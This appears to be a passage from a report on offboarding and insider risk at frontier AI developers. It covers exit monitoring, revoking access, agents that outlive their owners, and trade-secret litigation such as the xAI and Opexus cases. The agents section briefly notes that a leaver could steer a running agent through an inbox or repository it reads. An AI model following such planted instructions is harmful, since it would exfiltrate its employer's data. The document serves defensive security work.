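It is less clear what, if anything, left the company. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Both could be true, since a company has many confidential files other than weights, source code and customer data.

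Prosecutors also say they found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on his personal computer, made throughout September, many of which include discussion of possible trade secrets. The defence replies that prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) reports both claims. If the recordings were made throughout September, some predate the device that prosecutors say he planted around the 28th.

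Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail in October but agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Prosecutors have since asked to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His lawyer says he has complied with every condition of his release and won't flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

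Whatever the verdict, the allegations point to a weakness in monitoring that starts only when an employee resigns. Alfozan was going on parental leave, and nothing public suggests that he had given notice. Building access and AI tool use would have offered more promising signals. The complaint says he had no authority to enter the conference room, and he had also allegedly used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' travel. People state what they want when they type a request to such a tool, which a list of opened files doesn't show, so a security team could reasonably ask why an engineer on a product team wanted that information.

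The FBI also says he used his wife's AI chatbot to work out how to plant the device (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). An employer would normally be unable to see that activity, and it would be alarming if it could.

### What monitoring can pick up

**Transfer logs** record which account sent how much data where, whether by upload, email, USB stick or printer. CERT published a simple rule for monitoring email. It checks messages that listed departing staff sent outside the company in the last 30 days, and alerts an analyst if a day's total exceeds a set size. The rule is cheap to run, but it depends on the personnel department telling the security team who is leaving. The size limit also makes it less suited to detecting the copying of algorithmic secrets, for which the destination and the document's sensitivity label matter more than the volume.

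**Unusual-behaviour alerts** compare what someone does with what they did before and with what colleagues in similar jobs do. They can catch behaviour that no fixed rule covers, such as a researcher suddenly opening another team's notes at night. They also produce many false alarms, because people who change projects open unfamiliar files, and people who are about to leave often read widely to write handover notes. AI agents add to the false alarms, because one ordinary request can lead an agent to open hundreds of documents on an employee's behalf. Unless logs separate what the agent read from what the person saw or sent elsewhere, almost everyone will look unusual.

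**Looking back** means searching the logs from the months before someone gave notice, so the developer doesn't have to guess who will leave. Ding's case suggests keeping transfer logs for at least two years and searching all of them for the few people in the full tier. For a standard exit, 90 days seems more proportionate. A look-back only finds copying that has already happened, but it can still be very useful if the person hasn't left yet, because the company can ask for the files while it still has their laptop and their attention.

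None of these methods can detect someone photographing a screen with a phone, making a recording or memorizing information. Some companies put a faint mark on each screen that identifies the user, so that a leaked photograph can be traced, but this mostly deters people who expect the photograph to surface.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose 1,000 people leave a developer and 5 of them copy something they shouldn't. If the developer's system flags 80% of those 5 and 2% of the other 995, it catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags about 20 other people. The security team gets about 24 alerts, of which 4 are real.

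Only about one alert in six is right, even though the system sounds quite accurate, because honest leavers outnumber thieves by 199 to 1. Wrongly flagging even a small percentage of honest leavers produces more false alerts than correct ones.

The inputs here are invented. How far an alert can be trusted depends heavily on how many thieves there are, which nobody knows:

| Thieves per 1,000 leavers | Thieves flagged | Honest leavers flagged | Chance that an alert is right |
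|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 4% |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| 30 | 24 | 19 | 55% |

The rate in the bottom row is close to the share of former Apple staff at OpenAI whom Apple has accused, about 3%. Even at that rate, nearly half of the people flagged have done nothing wrong.

A second check can make alerts much more reliable. If an analyst reviews all 24 alerts, correctly clears 90% of the honest leavers and keeps 90% of the thieves, about 2 honest people and 3.6 thieves remain. The chance that a remaining case is real rises from 17% to 64%. However, the developer now catches an average of 3.6 of the 5 thieves, down from 4. The second check also has to use different evidence, because an analyst who looks at the same transfer and agrees that it was large adds no new information.

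Companies concentrate on leavers because running these alerts on all staff would produce too many false alarms. By the same calculation, a developer that ran them on 5,000 staff every month would get about 100 false alarms a month, and analysts faced with that many tend to stop reading them carefully. It seems better to log transfers for everyone, send an immediate alert only for the few actions that are almost never innocent (such as an attempt to move model weights), and leave the rest for the look-back.

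After an alert, the security team should preserve the logs and a copy of the work laptop before asking the person about it. The order matters because, if the allegations in the case of the three engineers are true, being caught prompted the couple to learn how to destroy evidence. The team should ask politely, since most flagged people are honest. Many will say that they were saving payslips or family photos, and can show it.

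### Privacy, trust and nationality

Privacy is the most obvious objection to monitoring. Work laptops hold messages to doctors, partners, lawyers and union representatives, and a log of someone's questions to an AI assistant may be more revealing than their email. Company ownership of the equipment, the usual justification, isn't enough everywhere. Several frontier developers have offices in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights held in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) that courts must ask whether an employer warned staff about monitoring beforehand, had good reasons for it and could have used something less intrusive.

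It is better for the developer to collect less data. Analysts can usually check logs of where files went without reading the files, and open the contents only once they have a specific reason. The developer can also hide a person's name until the second check. These limits make it harder to catch a thief who rewrites documents, as Ding allegedly did, since that is easier to detect by reading the contents.

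An employee collecting evidence of wrongdoing for a regulator may copy sensitive files shortly before leaving, just as a thief would, so even carefully set alert thresholds will flag some honest people. The person who reviews alerts should therefore not report to the managers whom the files might embarrass.

Trust is harder to protect. If giving notice triggers an investigation, people who know this will delay their notice, and a thief will copy earlier. Staff who feel watched may also stop reporting their own mistakes, which are a large part of insider risk. Supporters of monitoring point out that banks and defence contractors do it and still manage to hire people, though those employees generally know about the monitoring when they take the job. A developer can partly match this by publishing the rules internally and applying them to executives too. A review of past activity is also less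 insulting if everyone in the same tier goes through it than if it starts because a manager has a bad feeling.

**Nationality** is a poor filter for choosing which leavers to watch, though it is the most tempting one because the prominent prosecutions involve alleged links to China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. It does carry some information, since foreign states recruit among their own citizens and diasporas and can put pressure on relatives at home. But suppose 400 of the 1,000 leavers are foreign nationals and 3 of the 5 thieves are among them. Their rate of theft is then more than twice that of the other leavers, yet 397 of the 400 are honest, and a company that watched only them would miss 2 of the 5 thieves.

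Like CERT's cases, the prosecutions are a poor guide to the true rates, because investigators find more where they look harder. The Justice Department's China Initiative, begun in 2018 to pursue economic espionage, led to several failed cases against scientists. The department ended it in 2022, after critics said it treated people of Chinese descent as suspects. A frontier developer that treated staff as suspects because of their descent would risk breaking discrimination law and losing researchers it can't easily replace.

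Behavior is usually more informative than citizenship. Ding had an undisclosed job running a company in the same field and was sending confidential documents to a personal account. Either fact would justify questions about any employee, whatever their nationality. Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November 2026, so a rule based on citizenship might have stopped applying to him within weeks.

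## Ending a leaver's access

Every leaver's access has to end, even though the large majority would never misuse it. Once someone has gone, nobody notices odd behaviour on their account, which makes it attractive to outsiders. In February 2024 the US cyber defence agency, CISA, described how an intruder entered a state government's network through a former employee's administrator account, probably with a password leaked in a separate breach. CISA did not suggest that the former employee was involved. A developer can therefore honestly describe closing accounts as routine protection for both sides.

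### What three companies missed

Opexus, a Washington contractor, hosted records for US federal agencies. On 18 February 2025 it fired two engineers, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, in a single online meeting after discovering Sohaib's criminal record, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. At about 4:50 pm it disabled Sohaib's Windows account and his VPN, the encrypted connection into its network. Five minutes later he tried to get back in and failed.

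Muneeb was still connected. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), he issued his first command to delete a database at 4:56 and had deleted about 96 by 5:52, or one every 35 seconds on average. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the logs. At 6:22 he began copying 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive. An earlier Bloomberg report, carried in Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), says he deleted just over 30 databases, and did so during the meeting. By either account he needed only minutes, and some of the data was permanently lost.

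Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026. The US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists his sentencing date as 16 December. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy, password trafficking and other charges.

Opexus closed one twin's access on time, so it evidently knew how, but it did not check that it had done the same for the other. The company admitted that the terminations "were not handled in an appropriate manner" and retrained its personnel staff, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. In a letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2026), its chairman, Bill Cassidy, asked why Opexus had not ended access immediately and what safeguards it had to limit deletions. Such safeguards cover more cases than ending access immediately does, because an employee who expects to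 be fired can act before the meeting. Requiring two people to approve the deletion of a production database would help both before and after the firing.

Prosecutors also say Muneeb took about 5,400 usernames and passwords belonging to users of a government complaints portal, and was still trying them on other websites in December 2025. Closing his own account couldn't stop him from using these logins, so the users needed a warning to change their passwords.

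At Cisco the gap lasted much longer. Sudhish Ramesh resigned in about April 2018 and entered Cisco systems hosted on Amazon Web Services (AWS) about five months later, on 24 September. He used his own Google Cloud account to run code that deleted 456 virtual machines, according to the US Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Pleads Guilty To Damaging Cisco's Network* (2020). This shut down more than 16,000 accounts on Webex Teams, Cisco's meeting and messaging service, for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded customers over $1 million. A judge sentenced Ramesh to two years in prison, according to the department's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network*.

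Prosecutors' announcements don't name the credential the former Cisco engineer used to hack Webex. ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* says it was his AWS key. If so, Cisco had failed to revoke a key that worked from anywhere, without a Cisco laptop.

Cash App Investing, the share-trading arm of the payments company Block, had a written policy of closing leavers' access immediately. But one employee had built a database for reconciling trades in a web account outside the company's security network. The account had its own login, and he was its only regular user. When he resigned in October 2021, the company closed his other accounts but missed this one, according to the *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent*, its 2025 settlement with FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. Block (2022) dates his download of customer reports to 10 December,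 about two months after he left. The reports held the names and account numbers of about 8.2 million customers, but no passwords or Social Security numbers.

The company noticed in March 2022. It accepted a $375,000 fine without admitting or denying the findings, and Block and Cash App Investing agreed to a $15 million settlement that also covered a second incident, according to ABC News' *Are you a Cash App user?*. The company had not added the database to the list of things to close, even though it knew about the database and began moving it into its main systems the same month he left. Changing the login first would have been much quicker than finishing the move.

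### The procedure in order

*Staff exit strategy*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), tells employers to decide who makes sure the exit policy is followed when someone leaves. The Ministry of Justice's *End or change of employment* gives that job to managers, who must keep a checklist. But managers can forget, and sometimes the manager is the one leaving. It seems safer for the end date in the personnel system to start the process automatically and for the manager to add whatever is missing. Contractors often don't appear in that system, so their accounts should expire on a fixed date unless an employee renews them.

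The American standards body NIST sets five duties in its main catalogue of security controls, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. An organisation must disable access within a period it chooses, revoke credentials, hold an exit interview that covers security, recover property, and keep its own access to whatever the leaver controlled. NIST doesn't dictate a sequence for closing accounts, but some steps undo others if they come in the wrong order. A workable sequence is:

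1. Remove the leaver's power to delete production data, read model weights or create accounts. Harm from these is fast and hard to reverse, and an administrator who can create accounts can get back in after losing their own.
2. Disable the single sign-on account, the one login that opens most company services. Deleting it would be a mistake, because files and logs may disappear with it.
3. End live sessions. After a login, many services give the browser or phone a token that works for hours or days without another password check, so a disabled account can still have a working session. This step has to follow the previous one, or the leaver can simply log in again.
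4. Revoke access keys and tokens, which programs use instead of passwords and which often bypass single sign-on. Every cloud provider and computing cluster needs its own search. Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run clusters, has no built-in way to revoke a user's certificate, so administrators have to remove the permissions attached to it or wait for it to expire.
5. Remove the leaver from code hosting, chat and outside services. On GitHub, a "deploy key" that lets a program read a repository belongs to the repository and keeps working after its creator leaves. Staff may also have signed up for services that the security team has never heard of. Searching company email for sign-up messages, and expense claims for subscriptions, will find some of them.
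6. Change shared passwords and keys, starting with the most powerful. Doing this earlier might let a leaver with a live session read the new ones.
7. Recover equipment and wipe company data from personal phones. The developer should check whether a shared account still sends its login codes to the leaver's number.

When someone is dismissed in the office, their badge should stop working at the same time as their main account. ProtectUK, a British police-backed security service, also advises changing door codes and combination locks. The leaver may also have equipment from clients or partners. Muneeb Akhter allegedly tried to get into a Department of Homeland Security laptop two days after Opexus fired him, and later drove to Texas with a government identity card.

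Someone other than the person who closed the accounts should then confirm that the leaver no longer has access. They should check each system's list of active users, sessions and keys rather than rely on closed tickets. They should also look for activity after the accounts were closed and for accounts that the leaver created in recent months.

### Agents and jobs that outlive their owner

AI agents and scheduled jobs make a leaver's access harder to end because they can keep running after the leaver has gone. An agent that uses its owner's login usually stops when the session ends. Others use a token that renews automatically, or run under a machine account that the leaver set up, so disabling the leaver's own account may not stop them.

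An agent left running might send a nightly report to the leaver's private storage, perhaps because they set it up that way for an innocent reason. The leaver may also be able to steer the agent without logging in. If it takes instructions from an email inbox or a public code repository, anyone can send it instructions, and the leaver knows which ones it will follow.

Stopping all of a leaver's agents and jobs at once can also cause problems. A forgotten job may make backups or renew a security certificate, and the company may not notice for weeks that it has stopped. It's usually better to pause each agent or job, read its instructions, check where it sends data, and restart it under a team account with new credentials and a named owner. Changing only the owner's name in a register would leave the old token working.

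Closing an account can set off sabotage. In 2025 a federal jury in Ohio convicted Davis Lu, a software developer who had planted code that checked whether his account at his employer was still active. When the company disabled the account in 2019, the code locked out thousands of users. Before dismissing someone who runs infrastructure, an AI developer should search its scheduled jobs for that person's username and make sure it has recent backups the person can't reach.

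All this is much easier if every agent and job has an owner and an expiry date from the start. Without them, a system can end up like the Cash App database, which still worked but was regularly used by only one person and watched by nobody else.

### How soon to close access

After a friendly resignation, most access can reasonably continue through the notice period. The person needs it to hand over their work, and anyone who planned to copy files has probably had the chance already. As with monitoring, harsh treatment would also encourage people to delay giving notice. However, known thefts cluster in the last month of employment and mostly involve authorised access. The developer can therefore remove permissions that are rarely needed for a handover, such as reading model weights or exporting whole repositories, when the person gives notice, and leave the rest until a set hour on the last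 day.

The case for reducing a leaver's access is stronger when they are moving to a rival, because every further research meeting adds to what they will remember. The developer can stop sharing new results with them while leaving their existing projects open for handover. Or it can pay them to stay at home for the notice period, which protects more but gives up most of the handover. Restricting only people who name a rival rewards those who keep quiet about their plans. It therefore makes more sense to base the restrictions on what a leaver knows, as in the three exit tiers, and treat the destination as one reason to raise the tier.

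The strongest argument for closing a dismissed employee's access before or during the meeting is how little time Muneeb Akhter needed to delete databases. Official deadlines are much looser. TAMU-CC's *PS-4 Personnel Termination*, a Texas university's version of the NIST control, allows 72 hours. Cloudaware's *PS-4 Personnel Termination (L)(M)(H)* says that FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, allows four hours for low-risk systems. The limit is one hour in the defence version of myctrl.tools' *PS-4 Personnel Termination*. Muneeb's last deletion came 62 minutes after his dismissal, so a company could have met even the one-hour limit and still lost nearly all of the 96 databases.

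American employers often cut access before telling people they have lost their jobs. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) accepts the security reason for this but describes the practice as neither generous nor humane. Finding out from a failed login is humiliating and may create the grievance the employer fears. A developer can avoid most of this by removing only the most dangerous permissions a few minutes before the manager breaks the news, and the rest during the conversation. In a large layoff, staff without sensitive access could keep email and chat for a few hours to say goodbye. If a dismissed employee has recently reported a safety problem, the developer should also preserve their files and record why it acted when it did, since a sudden lockout can look like retaliation.

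### A dismissal minute by minute

Suppose a developer dismisses an infrastructure engineer in the office at 2:00 pm. She helps run a training cluster, and the security team has listed 40 accounts, keys, sessions and jobs in her name.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | The security engineer in charge checks the list, confirms that two other people can run the cluster, and searches its scheduled jobs for her username |
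| 1:45 | The security engineer makes a backup that she can't reach |
| 1:55 | She loses the power to delete data, read weights and create accounts |
| 2:00 | Her manager tells her the news; the security engineer runs a script that disables her main account, ends her sessions and turns off her VPN and badge |
| 2:02 | Four items remain open: a terminal session on the cluster, a key at a second cloud provider, an AI agent, and an account at a data-labelling firm |
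| 2:03 | The security engineer ends the terminal session and revokes the key |
| 2:05 | The security engineer pauses the agent, which was moving files between storage systems |
| 2:10 | A personnel officer collects her laptop and gives her a contact for pay, personal files and questions |
| 2:15 | A second security engineer checks every system for activity in her name since 2:00 |
| 2:25 | The labelling firm confirms that it has closed her account |
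| 2:30 | The security team starts changing the shared passwords and keys she knew |
| 6:00 | The team changes the last of them |
| Next day | The second engineer repeats the search, and a colleague takes over her jobs and the agent |

If this engineer had followed the same timing as in the Opexus case, they would have first tried to delete something at 2:06, eleven minutes after losing the ability to do so.

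The agent is the weakest part of the plan. If it had its own credentials, cutting her access at 1:55 wouldn't have affected it, and it could have kept moving files for ten minutes. Pausing it at 1:55 would be safer, though she might notice and guess what was coming. That risk is probably worth taking for an agent with access to weights or production data.

If she worked from home, the developer would have to lock her laptop remotely at 2:00 and arrange to collect it. The Akhters still had their Opexus laptops after being dismissed, and three days later someone wiped both by reinstalling the operating system.

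### How an auditor could judge the process

The obvious measure is how long it takes to close a leaver's access. The time should run from the end of the job, since the failure may be a late request to remove access, until the last item is closed. Cash App Investing closed most of its leaver's accounts in October 2021 and would have scored well on its main systems, but the leaver's access to the database stayed open for about five months. Averages can hide a slow case. If access is closed in five minutes for each of 199 leavers and in 150 days for one, the median is still five minutes. An auditor should also ask for the slowest case and look at dismissals separately.

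Counting the accounts, keys and sessions still open after people leave is a better test. The auditor should start from payroll and contractor records, because the security team's own list omits anyone the team wasn't told about. A small sample can easily miss problems. If 2% of departures leave something open, a sample of 25 has only about a 40% chance of including one of them, and the auditor would need about 150 for a 95% chance. Comparing all former staff with all active accounts usually takes less work, since a computer can do it every night, but it covers only the systems the company knows about.

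To test for unknown systems, the auditor could create a fictional employee with 20 kinds of access, including a cloud key, a scheduled job and an account at an outside service. After the company "dismisses" this employee, the auditor would count how many still work. The people who run the process shouldn't know which departure is the test.

A few other figures would help:

- how many agents and jobs still belong to someone who has left, which should be zero
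- how long the company takes to change shared secrets after someone who knew them leaves
- how long it takes to notice that somebody has used a leaver's credential, which took Cash App Investing about three months
- how often the process locks out the wrong person or breaks a working service

The last of these is a check on the others. A security team judged only on speed has good reason to revoke access without checking what depends on it, and engineers who have lost a week's work that way will start keeping spare credentials.

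## Recovering copied material and going to court

To get back files that a leaver has already copied, a developer depends on the leaver's cooperation and, if that fails, on a judge.

### The exit meeting and what follows

For most leavers, recovery takes one short meeting. Someone collects the equipment, reviews what the person must keep confidential, asks whether any company material is on their own devices or accounts, and gives them a statement to sign. Asking in a friendly way will probably recover a lot of material, since many people have work files at home by accident, such as notes that sync to a personal phone.

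xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li shows how much such a statement can cover. People who leave xAI certify that they have searched diligently for company documents and returned them. If they used a personal computer or account for work, they also promise to give xAI a copy of the material, delete their own, and let the company check.

A signed certificate proves that the person knew the rules and claimed to have followed them, but the claim may be false, as Google found when Linwei Ding signed a similar statement. A false certificate is easier to prove than theft of a trade secret, though, and two of xAI's five claims against Li are based on one. The developer should finish reviewing the transfer logs before the meeting so that it can ask about particular files.

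If the answers are unsatisfactory, the developer can gather more evidence, though every source of it has gaps:

| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Return of devices | What is on them, and often which drives or accounts the person connected | Where any copies went next |
| Signed statement | What the leaver knew and claimed | Whether the claim is true |
| Transfer logs | Which files went where, and when | Photographs, memory and later copying |
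| Disk image (an exact copy of a whole drive, including traces of deleted files) | The state of one device on one date | Other devices, and data the drive has overwritten |
| Check of personal accounts by consent | Whether particular files are in the accounts the leaver disclosed | Accounts the leaver didn't mention |
| Demand letter | That the leaver had clear notice of the complaint | Anything about the files themselves |
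| Court order | Sworn answers, with penalties for lying or refusing | Whether the answers are complete |

As with an alert, the first step is to preserve the logs and the work laptop. The logs need to be stored where the leaver can't alter them. xAI alleges that Li deleted his browser history and system logs, then renamed and compressed the files he copied. The company still found the transfer because its security software had kept its own logs.

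A check of personal accounts is easier to accept if an independent examiner does it, looks only for listed files and reports only the matches. xAI's agreement with Li went much further and covered any communication about AI or his field of work. An honest former employee would have good reason to refuse terms that broad.

### Why deletion is hard to confirm

If a leaver uploads a file to a personal cloud account, the account may sync it to a phone and a home computer, and the computer may back it up to an external drive. Deleting the cloud copy can leave the backup intact. An examiner who doesn't find the file has shown only that it isn't in the places they searched.

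Examiners often search by fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Renaming a file doesn't change its fingerprint, but compressing it or editing one character does. An empty folder is ambiguous because someone who deleted the files as instructed can leave much the same traces as someone who copied them elsewhere first.

The developer should first ask the leaver to stop using the material and leave it untouched, rather than delete it. An examiner should then copy the material, and only afterwards delete it. This gives the developer a record of what the person had and protects an honest leaver from a later accusation of destroying evidence.

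### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train its Grok model. Most public information about his departure comes from xAI, and he denies wrongdoing.

In the summer of 2025, xAI helped Li sell about $7 million of his shares in two transactions. He received the money from the second on 25 July, the day xAI alleges he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He resigned on 28 July and signed the exit certificate on 1 August, his last day. The share sales are weak evidence of a plan to steal, since anyone thinking of leaving might want to sell, and xAI itself arranged the purchases.

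xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of security logs. That was 17 days after the alleged upload and 10 days after Li's last day. A review when he resigned could have found it while he still worked there. xAI says that it held off investigating because it relied on his certificate, which is a good reason not to treat a signature as a substitute for looking.

The same day, xAI emailed Li a demand letter asking him to return and delete the data, describe what he had taken, give xAI access to his storage, and say whether he had shared anything. According to xAI, he then changed the password to the account that held the files. Demand letters always carry this risk because they warn the recipient. A developer with strong reason to expect that evidence will be destroyed can go to court first. In extraordinary circumstances, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act allows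 a judge to order a seizure without telling the other side.

Li and a criminal defence lawyer met xAI on 14 and 15 August. xAI says he admitted, in person and in a handwritten statement, to taking the files and concealing what he had done. The complaint paraphrases the statement, so it is hard to tell exactly what he conceded. The reported admission may be consistent with his later denial, because someone could admit to copying files and still deny that they were trade secrets or that he meant to use them.

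On 18 August he agreed to let an expert copy his devices and accounts. xAI says he left out the new password, and that the expert's work revealed other accounts he hadn't disclosed. His lawyer replied that he didn't remember the password or the accounts. xAI sued on 28 August.

Five days later, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, which preserves the status quo until a fuller hearing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, list every place where he had kept xAI's material, and help recover any password he had forgotten. It also barred him from deleting anything and required him to answer xAI's questions under oath within ten days.

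The order also barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing it with a competitor's staff, until xAI confirmed that all its material in his possession was gone. This gave xAI a lot of power over when he could start, since deletion is hard to confirm and xAI had a commercial interest in keeping him from OpenAI. That power was limited because the order would lapse on 7 October unless the judge or the parties extended it. It would be safer to let a neutral examiner decide when the search is finished.

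Lin gave xAI most of what it requested. Her main changes let Li buy new devices and protect conversations with his lawyers, and limited the search to accounts and devices he had used since joining xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer conceded early in the hearing that there would be an order. The order is therefore weaker evidence against him than one he had fully contested.

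Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of posts by a law firm, uses Li's court filings to describe FBI searches of his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Agents took three phones, several computers and a flash drive, among other things, and Li learned that he was the subject of a federal criminal investigation. He could not hand over devices that the FBI was holding, and anything he told xAI under oath might help prosecutors.

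OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li, and he never worked there. xAI was still suing him in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). As of early December 2026, no criminal charge against him appears to be public.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, after eight xAI employees had left to join it at around the same time. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring them to get xAI's source code and other secrets.

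To win a case against a former employee's new employer, a developer must prove more than that the employee took files. As OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) sets out, xAI had to allege facts suggesting that OpenAI itself acquired a secret by improper means, or disclosed or used one without consent. Alternatively, xAI could try to show that OpenAI induced the theft or was legally responsible for employees who used the secrets while working there.

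xAI pointed out that an OpenAI recruiter had messaged Li about a link to online storage the day before he allegedly copied the files. OpenAI replied that the link led to documents about pay and benefits, in a folder to which Li couldn't upload anything. xAI also accused a second engineer of copying source code to a personal laptop, but its own complaint said that he had deleted the code before he started at OpenAI.

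Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, saying the company should have investigated properly before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

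Beck Reed Riden points out that the order against Li made xAI's case against OpenAI harder. Because Li never started the job there, xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had benefited from his work. The order still looks like the right choice for xAI, because keeping source code away from a competitor is worth more than a stronger claim for damages after the competitor has it.

xAI's revised complaint focused on a presentation that it said Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI had earlier denied that any such presentation took place. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time for good. She held that asking candidates about their past work is routine, and that nobody could infer from it that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal secrets.

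At this stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Nobody had searched OpenAI's systems for xAI's code, so the ruling is little evidence of whether any of it got there. xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has asked xAI to pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. To recover them, OpenAI must show that xAI sued in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that xAI was wrong. No decision on the appeal or the costs appears to be public.

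Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, unlike xAI's, alleges misconduct by the new employer itself. Apple says that OpenAI encouraged applicants to study confidential material before interviews and bring components and prototypes to "show-and-tell" sessions at its offices, according to Fortune. Apple attributes such requests to Tan, its former vice president, who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. It has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple hasn't properly identified the secrets, and Apple has opposed the request, according to MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).

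### Secrets, skill and memory

The Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't protect information that others can readily find out, or that its owner hasn't taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The measures don't have to be perfect. xAI lists its measures as staff training, background checks, encrypted devices, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated security team.

In its formal answer to xAI's suit, OpenAI (2025) challenged this list, claiming that xAI had staff discuss work in personal messaging apps on their own phones, and that some former employees kept receiving xAI information after leaving the company and trying to leave the chats. If that is right, xAI was sending confidential information to the people it most needed to cut off. Poor offboarding can therefore expose a developer's secrets and weaken its legal claim to them.

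Misappropriation is the legal wrong of acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of a duty of secrecy, or of disclosing or using it without consent. Merely having a secret is not misappropriation. A researcher who learned a training method at work acquired it properly and does nothing wrong by still knowing it after leaving. But uploading the company's code to a personal account may itself be an improper acquisition, even if the person never opens the files again.

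Some American states, but not California, let an employer argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. Beck Reed Riden traces California's rejection of this argument to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which a court reasoned that such claims would turn confidentiality agreements into bans on working for competitors. The federal act also bars judges from restricting someone's new job merely because of what the person knows. They need evidence that the person threatens to misuse it. The evidence against Li concerned copied files, which helps explain how xAI could get such a strict order.

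General skills that people build up over a career, such as spotting that a training run is going wrong or designing a fair test of a model, belong to the employee. The exact mixture of data that made one unreleased model better at mathematics is much more likely to be a trade secret, and memorising it doesn't change that. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a client list can remain a trade secret even if a former employee has it only in his memory.

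Many things fall between these, and a researcher can't easily separate them. Suppose she spent six months learning that a promising method fails on large models. At her next job, a colleague proposes the same method and she says she doubts it will work. Her doubt could save her new employer millions of dollars. But she may have revealed nothing specific, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to recommend an experiment she believes is useless.

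Even when a former employee reveals a remembered secret, the company will struggle to prove it. A conversation leaves no log, and to sue, the company must describe the secret precisely enough for the other side to respond. It can ask the court to keep the details from the public, but the other side's lawyers will still learn which idea it values.

Proving that a rival used a secret is harder for AI than for most products. Frontier developers release improved models so often that a sudden gain proves little, and a training method leaves no obvious mark on the finished model. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), by contrast, a self-driving car company persuaded a judge to act partly because a former executive's new firm had shown advanced driving ten weeks after he left. An expert said that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. In another case, a competitor's software contained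 the same odd bugs as the original. A developer could put a few distinctive but harmless quirks in its code to help identify copied code if a court ordered a search, but these would not help identify an idea that someone had rewritten from memory.

A lawsuit over secrets in a former employee's memory is mainly useful in the unusual case where someone says or writes something incriminating.

### Civil suits and criminal charges

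The federal government can prosecute trade secret theft as a crime, as it did in Ding's case. A civil suit can concern the same files as a prosecution but gives the developer different things.

| | Civil suit | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The developer | Prosecutors |
| Proof needed | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Main ways to get evidence | Document requests, sworn questioning, court-ordered examination of devices | Search warrants, usually without warning |
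| Possible results | Return of files, limits on their use, money | Prison, fines |
| Speed | xAI got its emergency order 5 days after suing Li | A jury convicted Ding almost two years after prosecutors first charged him |

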